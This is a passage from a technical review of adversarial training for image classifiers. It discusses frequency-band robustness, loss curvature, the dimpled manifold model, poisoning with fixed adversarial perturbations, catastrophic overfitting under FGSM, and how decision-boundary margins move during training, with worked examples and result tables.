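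Maiya and colleagues came closest to running this test on real networks, and their results mostly agree with the example. They restricted the perturbations used in adversarial training to chosen frequencies by removing the other DCT frequencies from the gradient before each PGD step. The trained networks resisted attacks at the frequencies used in training. Those trained with middle- or high-frequency perturbations also resisted attacks over a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while those trained with low-frequency perturbations resisted a narrower range. If low-frequency shifts were enough to make a network ignore high frequencies, low-frequency training should also protect against high-frequency attacks.

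In another experiment, they mixed low- and high-frequency perturbations with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\text{low}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\text{high}}).$$

Here $\nabla_{\text{low}}$ and $\nabla_{\text{high}}$ are the parts of the loss gradient in the lower and upper halves of the spectrum, and $\alpha$ is the step size. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy first rose as $\lambda$ increased and then fell steeply. Maiya and colleagues attribute the fall to the missing high-frequency perturbations. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, where ordinary networks are vulnerable mainly at lower frequencies, putting more weight on low frequencies made the networks more robust. On ImageNet, however, robustness dropped sharply at $\lambda = 0.9$.

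These results suggest that the answer to the NeurIPS referee's question is no for CIFAR-10, but they do not settle it. Maiya and colleagues measured accuracy under attack, not margins. Taking the sign of a filtered gradient also creates some energy at the frequencies the filter removed, so their $\ell_\infty$ perturbations did not stay strictly within the chosen band. A direct test would use $\ell_2$ perturbations, which do stay within the band, and then measure the high-frequency margins.

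If the answer is negative, most of the proposed mechanism still holds. The perturbations hide discriminative features, and the network becomes invariant to those features. But on CIFAR-10 the attack would hide the high-frequency features directly, and the parallel with the synthetic dataset would lose its main evidence from real images.

### Networks that rely on low frequencies without being robust

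The growth of the high-frequency margins may also matter less for robustness than its size suggests. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the network trained on low-pass images was as insensitive to high frequencies as the adversarially trained one, yet its accuracy under attack was 0.05%. An unrestricted attack finds the nearest boundary, which for that network was evidently at low frequencies. In the worked example, dropping the high-frequency feature was enough only because the low-frequency one was robust. Real images also contain fragile low-frequency features, and adversarial training has to counter these too. The smaller rise in the low-frequency margins therefore probably produces most of the robust accuracy.

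The benefit of a frequency constraint depends on the images. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) added a penalty to ordinary training for differences between a network's logits for an image and those for its low-pass version. This gave no robustness on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs whose useful information is mostly at low frequencies, a network trained with such a penalty had 41% accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03.

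*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a different kind of robust network, that a correlation between frequency and robustness can be misleading. The study examined convolutional networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity, which makes them somewhat more robust. Across these networks and their controls, robustness correlated strongly with reliance on a middle band of frequencies (rank correlation 0.98) and with reliance on the lowest frequencies (0.87).

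The researchers then trained new networks to rely on these bands by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Relying on the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Relying on low frequencies improved it modestly, even though these networks' frequency profiles changed far more than those of the brain-matched networks. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency use is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust. They did not study adversarial training, but the low-pass results on CIFAR-10 support a similar conclusion about it.

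### Lower curvature

Another explanation of adversarial training concerns the shape of the loss rather than the choice of features. In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its gradient changes as the image changes. As a result, the network behaved almost linearly around each image.

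Curvature matters because it lets the loss rise faster than the gradient at the image suggests. Let the gradient have length $g$, let the largest curvature be $\nu$, and suppose that the loss must rise by $c$ before the answer changes. If the loss is approximately quadratic near the image, a perturbation of length $r$ can raise it by at most $gr + \nu r^2/2$. The perturbation therefore needs a length of at least

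$$r = \frac{\sqrt{g^2 + 2\nu c} - g}{\nu}.$$

With $g = 1$ and $c = 2$, the minimum length is 2 when the curvature is zero, 1.24 when it is 1, and 0.19 when it is 100.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on curvature instead of adversarial examples. The penalty grows with the difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient a short distance away. They reported robustness comparable to that of adversarial training. The training loss still applied to the original images, so a network can become robust without moving its training samples, although sensitivity to sample position may still explain how adversarial training works.

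Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary at points found from 50 CIFAR-10 test images. At each point they computed the principal curvatures, which describe how strongly a surface bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. In ordinary networks, the boundary near a test image tended to bow away from it. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near test images and between pairs of them. The difference was larger in the subspaces where the boundary was closest than in random subspaces. The type of training affected the boundary's curvature and its distance from the images much more than the architecture or standard accuracy did.

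Low curvature does not guarantee robustness. The ordinary classifier in the worked example has a flat boundary, but that boundary is only 0.125 from an average image because the classifier gives a large weight to a fragile feature. In the formula, a large gradient keeps $r$ small even when the curvature is zero. A robust network therefore also needs a small gradient, and giving up fragile features is one way to get it.

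The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about a network trained with the curvature penalty. If flattening is what makes networks robust, this network could be robust and still use high-frequency features on CIFAR-10. If robustness depends on no longer using fragile features, its high-frequency margins should grow as they do in adversarial training. Measuring its directional margins would show which prediction is right.

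### The dimpled manifold model

Another geometric account starts from the fact that natural images fill only a tiny part of the input space. Almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static. Researchers often picture natural images as a curved surface, called the image manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) that training first brings the decision boundary very close to the image manifold, then forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each training image on the correct side. An image of a cat therefore lies just above a boundary that runs almost parallel to the manifold, and a short step perpendicular to the manifold crosses it. On this account, adversarial perturbations look like noise because they lead away from all natural images,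 and adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

According to the dimpled manifold model, an ordinary network's boundary is close to natural images in directions in which those images hardly vary. This conflicts with the account of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, in which the boundary is close only in directions where the images contain discriminative features.

The low-pass experiment on CIFAR-10 gives some evidence against the dimpled manifold model. The filtered training images did not vary at high frequencies, so every high-frequency direction was perpendicular to them. Under the model, the boundary should stay close to the images in all perpendicular directions, but the margins at high frequencies became very large. The model could still hold within the low-frequency subspace, because the filtered images fill only a small part of it.

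Experiments with wrongly labelled images are less decisive. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on perturbed, relabelled images, and it could classify real photographs. Shamir and colleagues use dimples to explain this result. A perturbed dog image relabelled "frog" lies on the frog side of the old boundary, so a new network can fit the training set by placing a similar boundary between the perturbed images and the manifold, which leaves real dogs on the correct side.

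This explanation does not easily account for the adversarial examples that fooled only one network. They also lie across that network's boundary, but when Crawford and colleagues trained a new network on them, its accuracy was close to chance. A short step across one network's boundary is therefore not enough to train another network well, and the perturbation apparently has to contain something that other networks also learn.

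Shamir and colleagues also report that perturbations must be longer if they are confined to the image manifold. Confining them to a random $S$-dimensional subspace of the $D$-dimensional input space should also lengthen them, by a factor of $\sqrt{D/S}$, or about 4.9 for 128 dimensions on CIFAR-10. Only an increase well beyond this would show that the boundary is farther away along the manifold's directions than in a random subspace of the same dimension.

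Paiton and colleagues measured curvature and found flatter boundaries after adversarial training. This is also hard to reconcile with dimples that deepen without widening, because their sides would become steeper and their surfaces more curved. To fit the measurements, the dimples would have to widen or merge as they deepen.

### Directions off the image manifold

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju study robust networks using the same distinction between directions along the image manifold and directions away from it. They try to explain why a robust network's gradient with respect to the pixels often looks like a recognisable part of the image, while an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise.

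A network's gradient at an image can be split into a part along the manifold of natural images and a part perpendicular to it. If moving an image off the manifold hardly changes the network's output, the perpendicular part must be small, and the remaining part resembles a difference between natural images. An ideal classifier, one that knows the true probability of each class, has been proven to be more robust off the manifold than on it. Experiments found the same property in networks made robust by adversarial training, a penalty on the gradient's length, or training on images with random noise.

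This supports the idea that robust networks ignore directions without class information, and shows that adversarial training is not the only way to achieve this. But it does not explain the CIFAR-10 profile. The high-frequency features there are part of natural images and help an ordinary network classify them, so they lie along the manifold. An adversarially trained network ignores these features too, so it is invariant to more than an ideal classifier would be. Srinivas and colleagues call such robustness excessive, and *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) argues that adversarially trained networks neglect valuable information at high frequencies.

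The features that remain after adversarial training do not always make a network's confusions more sensible to a person. Paiton and colleagues recorded which classes lay across the decision boundary in the 50 directions where it was closest. After adversarial training, these neighbouring classes were more varied for every CIFAR-10 class except birds and ships. They found that closeness in the input space corresponded less to similarity in meaning than in ordinary networks, whereas one might expect a network that kept only the features people use to place cats mostly near other animals.

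## Experiments that move selected training images

Adversarial training perturbs every image at every step, so it is hard to tell which images move the boundary or whether the perturbations have to keep changing. Researchers have studied both questions by perturbing only some images, fixing the perturbations in advance, and attacking with a single gradient step.

### One hundred shifted images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 that classified 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and picked 100 of its 50,000 training images at random. For each one, they used DeepFool to find a small perturbation just large enough to change the network's classification. They replaced the 100 originals with the perturbed versions, kept the correct labels, and trained the network further. They then measured distances to the boundary again, both for the 100 images and for 1,000 unchanged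 training images.

Moving 100 images, 0.2% of the training set, made the boundary around them recede a long way in the direction of the original perturbation. The boundary changed far less around the 1,000 unmodified images, and test accuracy was still 90%.

Part of this retreat was unavoidable, because DeepFool leaves an image just on the wrong side of the boundary, and the network can classify the shifted image correctly only if the boundary moves past it. A retreat about as long as the perturbation would therefore show only that the network had learned its new training data. The boundary moved farther than that, and the extra distance is the evidence that it is sensitive to sample position.

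The cross-entropy loss helps explain how so few images can have an effect. If the network gives an image's true class a probability of $p$, the image pushes up the logit of that class with a strength of $1 - p$. This strength is 0.001 for an image whose true class has a probability of 0.999, and at least 0.5 for an image just across the boundary, because some other class is at least as probable as the true one. If all 49,900 unmodified images had a probability of 0.999, their strengths would add up to about 50, and so would those of the 100 shifted images.

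The experiment does not show that the network became robust, even around the 100 images. Each image received one fixed perturbation, and the large increase in distance to the boundary was in that direction. The boundary could still have been close in another direction. The network probably gained little robustness on new images, since the boundary hardly changed around training images that had not been moved.

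### The comparison with support vectors

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare the influence of a few samples to that of the support vectors in a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. In its basic form, this classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest samples on both sides. For samples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, it solves

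$$\min_{w,b} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

The solution has the form $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ can be non-zero only for samples that meet the condition with equality, which are the ones closest to the boundary. The samples with non-zero coefficients are called support vectors, and deleting all the others would not move the boundary.

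Suppose one class has samples at 2, 3 and 7 on a line, and the other has samples at −1 and −4. The boundary is at 0.5, halfway between the support vectors at 2 and −1. Moving the sample at 7 to 9 doesn't move the boundary, but moving the sample at 2 to 1 shifts it to 0.

The researchers point out two ways the comparison fails. First, a deep network is not guaranteed to maximise its margin in the input space. In their two-feature synthetic dataset, the network switched abruptly to the linear feature even though the alternating one allowed a margin several times as large. Second, the samples that support a network's boundary need not be the closest ones, which makes them much harder to identify.

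A flat boundary also moves as a whole, so one support vector affects the margins of distant samples. The 100 shifted images, however, mostly affected the boundary nearby, even though the network uses the same weights for every image.

### Weakening the attack near the boundary

If the closest images held the boundary in place, adversarial training should depend heavily on how it treats them. Researchers have disagreed for years about how to do so. According to Wang and colleagues, the adversarial training variants GAIRAT and MAIL give more weight to images near the boundary, on the grounds that these are the most vulnerable. Others, including MMA and TE, train less aggressively on such images. MMA adapts the perturbation budget to each image. TE is based on the reasoning that a fully confident label may be wrong for every perturbed version of an image already close to another class, so the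 network ends up memorising hard cases.

Wang and colleagues list robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack of 37.7% for GAIRAT and 39.6% for MAIL. The methods that are less demanding on images near the boundary score 37.2% (MMA) and 50.1% (TE). These methods differ in many other respects, so the scores are weak evidence about how to treat images near the boundary.

In 2026 Wang and colleagues tested the question more directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with PGD and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed. They split the correctly classified images into boundary samples, which an attack of only 0.8/255 could cause the network to misclassify, and the rest. They then trained more networks, reducing one group's perturbation to either 0.8/255 or zero while keeping the other's at full strength.

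Robustness barely changed when the researchers reduced the perturbations of the boundary samples to a tenth or removed the perturbations entirely. A moderate perturbation of these samples improved standard accuracy. Weakening the perturbations of all the other images badly damaged robustness.

The sizes of the groups probably explain part of this difference. A ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained with PGD classified 82.9% of unperturbed test images correctly and 51.8% of images under a ten-step PGD attack. About 31% of the images were therefore classified correctly but lay within 8/255 of a decision boundary. If their margins were spread evenly over that range, about 3% of all images would lie within 0.8/255 of a boundary. The other correctly classified images would make up about 80%, or roughly 25 times as many. Removing the perturbations from most of the training set makes the procedure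 nearly the same as ordinary training, so a large loss of robustness is expected.

An equally small group of images chosen at random would be a fairer comparison. If weakening their perturbations also had no effect on robustness, the experiment would show only that adversarial training works as well with weaker perturbations on any 3% of images. If robustness fell, the images near the boundary would matter less than average.

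Even so, the result counts against a close analogy with support vectors. In a support vector machine, 3% of the samples could easily include every support vector, and moving them would shift the whole boundary. Here, the network was about equally robust whether the nearest images were moved by up to 8/255 or left in place. These images must have had a large loss when fully perturbed, because a perturbation ten times as long as the one needed to cross the boundary usually takes an image well into another class. They therefore had a strong influence on the weight updates without making the network more robust.

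Wang and colleagues suggest that fully perturbed boundary samples contain no pattern that the network could apply to new images. Fitting them breaks the boundary into small, complicated pieces, which lowers standard accuracy. This agrees with the 100-image experiment, in which the network fit a few shifted images by changing the boundary almost only around them. General robustness seems to need perturbations on a large share of the images, most of which are not especially close to the boundary.

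Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the dependence on a few samples could be used to speed up adversarial training. The 2026 experiment suggests that one could skip the images nearest the boundary, but that would save little computation if they are only a few per cent of the dataset.

### Training on fixed perturbations

Perturbing every training image is not enough by itself. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used a trained network to perturb all the CIFAR-10 training images by at most 8/255, and kept the correct labels. The perturbations stayed fixed while new networks learned from the altered images, which looked almost unchanged to a person.

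Classifiers trained in the ordinary way on the altered images failed on unaltered photographs. A ResNet-18 scored about 6%, below the 10% expected from guessing, compared with about 95% after training on the original dataset. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered accuracy by only about four points. A small shift of the training samples can therefore change a network drastically, which is consistent with the claim that networks are sensitive to sample position, but the direction of the shift matters far more than its size.

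The network classified over 99.9% of the perturbed training images correctly, but only about 6% of the originals. The originals had become adversarial examples for the new network, since they differed only slightly from images that it classified correctly.

Fowl and colleagues explain this with the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Perturbing a dog image towards the cat class adds cat features, and because the label remains "dog", a new network trained on the image learns to associate those features with dogs. When the researchers perturbed all dog images towards the cat class, the new network classified real cats as dogs. Relabelling each perturbed image with the class that the original network assigned to it raised the new network's accuracy on unaltered photographs from about 6% to about 76%.

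Two further results support this explanation. A ResNet-18 still reached about 82% accuracy when trained on images whose perturbations were computed with an adversarially trained network. As in the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, an attack on such a network adds few misleading features. When a tenth of the training images were unaltered, accuracy was about 85%, slightly higher than the 82% from training on that tenth alone. In the unaltered images, cat features appear with the label "cat", so a rule that links those features to dogs no longer fits the whole training set.

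Training on fixed perturbations teaches a network the wrong rule, while renewing the perturbations during training makes it robust. Suppose that a faint pattern has a strength of +0.1 in every dog and −0.1 in every cat, and that an attack can change it by 0.2. In the original network, a high value counts as evidence for a dog, so the attack lowers the value to −0.1 in dogs and raises it to +0.1 in cats. A new network trained on these fixed images learns that a low value means a dog, which fits every training image but is wrong for every real photograph.

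In adversarial training, the attack responds to whatever rule the network has learned. Let $w$ be the weight that the network gives to the pattern, with a positive weight favouring "dog". After the attack, the pattern contributes the following amount to the correct answer for an image of either class:

$$0.1w - 0.2|w| = \begin{cases} -0.1|w| & \text{if } w > 0 \\ -0.3|w| & \text{if } w < 0. \end{cases}$$

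The contribution is negative for any nonzero weight, so the network does best by ignoring the pattern. If the network learns the reversed rule, the next attack raises the value in dogs to +0.3 and the rule fails. With fixed perturbations, training does not penalise the network for relying on a pattern that an attack could reverse.

Adversarial training also recovers most of the accuracy lost to the fixed perturbations. When Fowl and colleagues applied it to the altered dataset, accuracy on unaltered test images rose to 83%, about what Wang and colleagues measured after adversarial training on the original images. Each original photograph lies within 8/255 of its altered version, so a network that gives the same answer throughout that range also classifies the original correctly. In the calculation, training on the altered images with a renewed attack again makes the best weight zero.

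The fixed-perturbation result therefore supports only part of the explanation by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. It shows that small shifts can change which features a network uses in photographs, not just in synthetic data. But such a shift can also make the network use fragile features in the wrong way rather than stop using them. To make the network robust, the perturbations have to be updated as it changes.

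### Catastrophic overfitting

Even renewed perturbations fail if the attack no longer finds the network's weaknesses. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack that needs the least computation, takes a single PGD step the size of the whole perturbation budget. It finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear within that budget. Suppose the loss rises by $t - t^2$ after a fraction $t$ of the step. The slope at the image is 1, so a linear estimate predicts that the full step will raise the loss by 1. The full step actually leaves the loss unchanged, while half the step would have raised it by 0.25. An attack that takes several small steps can find this maximum, which FGSM steps past.

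Networks trained with FGSM often become more robust for several epochs and then lose all their robustness within a few updates, which is called catastrophic overfitting. During the collapse, accuracy against FGSM rises while accuracy against PGD falls to zero.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused this collapse deliberately by adding a feature to the training images. (Two of the researchers, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, also worked on the 2020 paper.) They chose a coarse DCT pattern $v(y)$ for each CIFAR-10 class, rounded its values to +1 or −1, and added it to every image of that class with strength $\beta$:

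$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

The pattern changes each colour value by $\beta$ and identifies the class perfectly. An attack with a budget below $\beta$ can weaken the pattern but not cancel it. The researchers trained networks with FGSM for different pattern strengths and for budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. They measured robustness using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on ordinary CIFAR-10 does not collapse. Adding a pattern to the images reduced robust accuracy to zero at these budgets when the pattern's strength was close to the budget. When the pattern was much weaker, the networks did not use it and were about as robust as before. When it was much stronger, they could classify robustly from the pattern alone. At 8/255, training collapsed for most pattern strengths, as it does on the original images, while at 2/255 it did not collapse.

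To see which features the networks used, the researchers tested them on the original images and on images carrying the pattern of a different class. They set the pattern's strength to 8/255 and the training budget to 6/255. After ordinary training, the network relied on the pattern alone and did no better than chance on the original images. After PGD training, it used both the pattern and the original content. The FGSM network also used both until about the eighth epoch, when its robustness collapsed. It then relied on the pattern, much like the ordinarily trained network.

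The network started using the easy feature again as soon as the attack stopped hiding it. These experiments suggest that only a working attack keeps an adversarially trained network from going back to a feature it had stopped using, which was unclear from the synthetic two-feature dataset.

### Why the attack stops working

The curvature of the loss appears to cause the failure. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues measured the loss's largest curvature at 100 training images throughout training. The curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD before the eighth epoch. It then levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it rose sharply and ended about 100 times as high. Before the collapse, the FGSM perturbations resembled the added patterns. Afterwards they looked like noise and had more of their energy at high frequencies, although the network relied heavily on the coarse patterns.

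The researchers conjecture that the curvature rises because the network has to combine two kinds of features. An attack with a budget of 6/255 can reduce a pattern of strength 8/255 to 2/255. The photograph also contains some of the same coarse patterns by chance, and these can outweigh what remains. To be robust, the network must therefore also use the photograph's original content, which is harder to learn and requires a more curved function. The extra curvature then makes FGSM fail, so the network no longer needs the harder features.

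They tested this by removing from each photograph the part that lay along the added patterns. A simple linear rule could then separate the classes robustly whenever the pattern was stronger than the attack budget. No combination of pattern strength and budget caused a collapse, and the curvature stayed low. This control changed the relation between the features but not the pattern or the attack, so it is good evidence that the combination of features matters.

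The same process may also cause catastrophic overfitting on unmodified images, but this is less certain. The curvature follows a similar course on ordinary CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The researchers also induced the collapse on other datasets, including a 100-class version of ImageNet, and with patterns chosen at random. On the ImageNet version, even PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, and only AutoAttack revealed that the networks were not robust.

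Removing features can also prevent a collapse. The table compares training on ordinary CIFAR-10 with training on the 2020 paper's low-pass version, which lacks high frequencies.

| Budget and training images | Standard accuracy, PGD training | Standard accuracy, FGSM training | Robust accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, original | 80.9% | 85.6% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
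| 8/255, low-pass | 80.3% | 81.1% | 49.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255, original | 68.0% | 76.3% | 29.2% | 0.0% |
| 16/255, low-pass | 66.9% | 78.6% | 28.4% | 0.0% |

At 8/255, filtering high frequencies out of the images raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from zero to 47.0%, close to the result with PGD. The PGD networks lost less than one point of robust accuracy with filtering, which fits the earlier finding that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks hardly use high frequencies. But at 16/255, filtering did not prevent catastrophic overfitting. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining features withstand an attack of 8/255 but not one of 16/255, so high-frequency features cannot be the only ones that lead to catastrophic overfitting.

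## How the boundary moves during training

Adversarial training is often described as pushing the decision boundary away from the training samples, and networks trained this way do end up with larger margins than ordinarily trained ones. Comparing finished networks does not show whether the boundary moves away from every image or only from most, or whether each weight update moves it in the right direction. Several studies have examined these questions by measuring margins during training.

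### Average margins over the epochs

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) used DeepFool to estimate the margins of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after every epoch. Its main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. It also covers a fully connected network trained on MNIST.

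Before ordinary training began, the boundary was very close to the images. The average margin jumped after the first epoch and then fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. It was still falling when the error rates had almost stopped changing. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ margins followed the same pattern, and training images were no farther from the boundary than test images.

Mickisch and colleagues considered and rejected two explanations for the decline. Overfitting should have raised the test error, but the error was still falling while the margins shrank. If the network were too small to combine accuracy with large margins, adversarial training could not have kept the same network's margins large. The second argument is weaker, because an adversarially trained network may keep its larger margins only at lower accuracy. It is strongest for MNIST, where the adversarially trained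 network also reached a near-optimal error rate.

For adversarial training, the researchers replaced half of the images in each batch with PGD examples. The average margin again jumped after the first epoch, but then stayed fairly high. It fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST, starting later than in ordinary training, and rose slightly on MNIST, where the $\ell_2$ margin was nearly twice as large as in ordinary training. So on Fashion-MNIST, after the first epoch, adversarial training mainly slowed the boundary's movement towards the images rather than pushing it further away.

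These averages include misclassified images, which were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. The margins of misclassified images shrank under both kinds of training, which is a sign of learning because the boundary has to reach a misclassified image before the network can classify it correctly. Just after the boundary passes, the image counts as correctly classified but has a margin close to zero, so it lowers the average for that group. According to Mickisch and colleagues, this explains only part of the decline in ordinary training, because the margins of correctly classified images also shrank more generally.

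The networks were small and the paper is unfinished. Its abstract mentions experiments on CIFAR-10, but according to a notice at the end, those results and a discussion of the architectures will follow in a later version. DeepFool also gives only upper bounds on the margins.

### Minimum and average margins

Shrinking margins seem to contradict the widespread belief that training maximises them. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu (2019) explain the apparent conflict by separating the smallest margin in a dataset from the average one. They give a correctly classified sample a positive margin $m(x_i)$ and a misclassified one a negative margin, and define

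$$m_{\min} = \min_i\, m(x_i), \qquad m_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m(x_i)|.$$

The first experiment used logistic regression to tell the zeros in MNIST from the ones. A linear classifier can separate these digits perfectly, and its margins have an exact formula. The minimum margin rose throughout training towards that of a support vector machine, as a theorem about gradient descent predicts. But the average margin dropped sharply in the early epochs and kept falling after the training error reached zero.

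Suppose, for example, that the positive class has nine samples at (4, 0) and one at (0, 3), the negative class is its mirror image through the origin, and a linear classifier $w \cdot x$ starts from $w = 0$. The first gradient step gives every sample equal influence, so $w$ points in the direction of the positive samples' sum, (36, 3). Nine samples in each class then have a margin of 3.99 and the tenth has 0.25, for an average of 3.61, which is the highest average any direction can give.

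As training continues, the loss on the nine well-classified samples becomes very small, so the remaining one has more influence on the updates. The boundary turns until $w$ points along (0.6, 0.8), where every sample has a margin of 2.4. The minimum margin has grown almost tenfold, while the average has fallen by a third. The average peaks after the first step and then declines, much as it did in the nonlinear networks that Mickisch and colleagues trained.

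Whether this makes the classifier more robust depends on the perturbation budget. In the example, robust accuracy rises from 90% to 100% with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, but falls from 90% to 0% with a budget of 3. The minimum and average margins don't determine how many margins exceed the budget.

Wu and Yu repeated the measurements on a linear classifier, a network with one hidden layer and a small convolutional network, each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The minimum margin rose and the average fell in all of them except the convolutional network on MNIST, whose average margin stayed between 0.94 and 1.08. For the networks, they estimated margins on 500 images by dividing the true class's lead by the steepest gradient they found among random points near each image. This method tends to underestimate margins, whereas DeepFool overestimates them, so the decline in the average margin is unlikely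 to be an artefact of either method.

In a classifier that still makes mistakes on its training data, the minimum margin is negative and belongs to the misclassified sample farthest from the boundary. When this margin rises, the boundary is moving closer to that sample from the correct side. The belief that training maximises margins therefore holds for the worst-placed samples, even if the boundary moves closer to most of the others.

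Wu and Yu showed that the decline in the average margin can be avoided by adding a term to the loss that rewards a large average margin. The added term made average margins two to three times as large in the linear classifiers and the networks with one hidden layer. They did not track margins during adversarial training.

### The speed of the boundary

An average can rise while many individual margins shrink. To look at individual images, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for how fast the boundary moves relative to a single image. Let $\phi(x, w)$ be the lead of the true class, its logit minus the highest of the others, in a network with weights $w$. The lead is positive when the network classifies the image correctly and zero on the boundary. Let $\hat{x}$ be the boundary point nearest to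 the image. The speed $s$ is the rate at which the margin $\|\hat{x} - x\|_p$ changes as the weights change:

$$s = \frac{\nabla_w \phi(\hat{x}, w) \cdot w'(t)}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}, w)\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The vector $w'(t)$ is the direction and rate of the weight update. Its product with $\nabla_w \phi$ is the rate at which the true class's lead over the other class grows at $\hat{x}$, where the two were tied. If that rate is positive, $\hat{x}$ moves to the correct side and the boundary moves away from the image. The denominator measures how steeply the lead changes with the input at $\hat{x}$. Where the lead is nearly flat, the boundary must move far to reach the next tie, so its speed is high. The denominator is the $\ell_2$ norm of the input gradient for $\ell_2$ margins, and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries for $\ell_\infty$ margins.

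The formula follows from two facts. First, the two classes' scores must stay equal at the nearest boundary point as the weights change, so the point has to move enough to cancel any difference the update creates between them. Second, for the $\ell_2$ norm, the shortest path from the image to the boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, so the gradient of the score difference with respect to the input gives the direction in which distance to the boundary is measured.

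For the linear classifier from the first section, $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, the point (2, 1) has an $\ell_2$ margin of 1. An update that changes the constant from −5 to −4.9 raises $g$ from 0 to 0.1 at the nearest boundary point. The gradient has length 5, so the margin grows by 0.1/5 = 0.02. Every correctly classified point on the other side of the line loses the same amount of margin. Shifting the boundary to increase one class's margins therefore reduces the other's, unless the boundary also bends.

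Xu and colleagues computed these speeds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ten PGD steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They computed one update of adversarial training for each of two partly trained networks. The first, from ordinary training, had 85% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The second, from adversarial training, had 75% standard accuracy and 42% robust accuracy. To find the nearest boundary points, they used FAB, an attack similar to DeepFool that favours points close to the original image.

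Among the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the update moved the boundary closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, and away from the other 70% or so. All of these images were in the batch the program used to compute the update.

These shares do not show how far the boundary moved, because Xu and colleagues scaled the speeds in each network so that the largest was 1. The shares also describe only one moment in training. An image's margin may shrink in one update and grow by more in the next, and a CIFAR-10 network goes through hundreds of updates in an epoch. Xu and colleagues also tracked the share over a full run of adversarial training, leaving out the first ten epochs, when the network classified too few images correctly. The share fell but never reached zero.

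The search for $\hat{x}$ also adds uncertainty, because FAB may find a boundary point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest of all. The formula then gives the speed of that part of the boundary. About 85% of the points passed a test for being locally closest, and the researchers kept only those.

### Training that favours small margins

Xu and colleagues designed a training method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), to reduce these conflicting movements. It adds to the ordinary loss on unperturbed images a cost that depends directly on each correctly classified image's margin $r$:

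$$h(r) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha r} & \text{if } r < r_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The loss falls as the margin grows, fastest where the margin is small. If an update cannot enlarge every margin, enlarging the smallest ones therefore reduces the total loss most. Images with margins above the cutoff $r_0$ have no influence.

To lower this loss, DyART needs the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, which the speed formula gives. Finding exact boundary points would require a separate gradient for every class at each search step. DyART avoids this by replacing the highest rival logit with a smooth combination of all the rival logits. This "soft" boundary is never farther from the image than the real one. DyART computes the margin loss only on correctly classified images, so it starts with ten epochs of ordinary training.

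The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a wide residual network, which is similar to ResNet-18 but larger, under AutoAttack with $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The main DyART result uses $\alpha = 3$, and all three versions use $r_0 = 16/255$.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
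| DyART, $\alpha = 0$ | 85.10% | 54.78% | 21.55% |
| DyART, $\alpha = 3$ | 85.55% | 54.69% | 20.79% |
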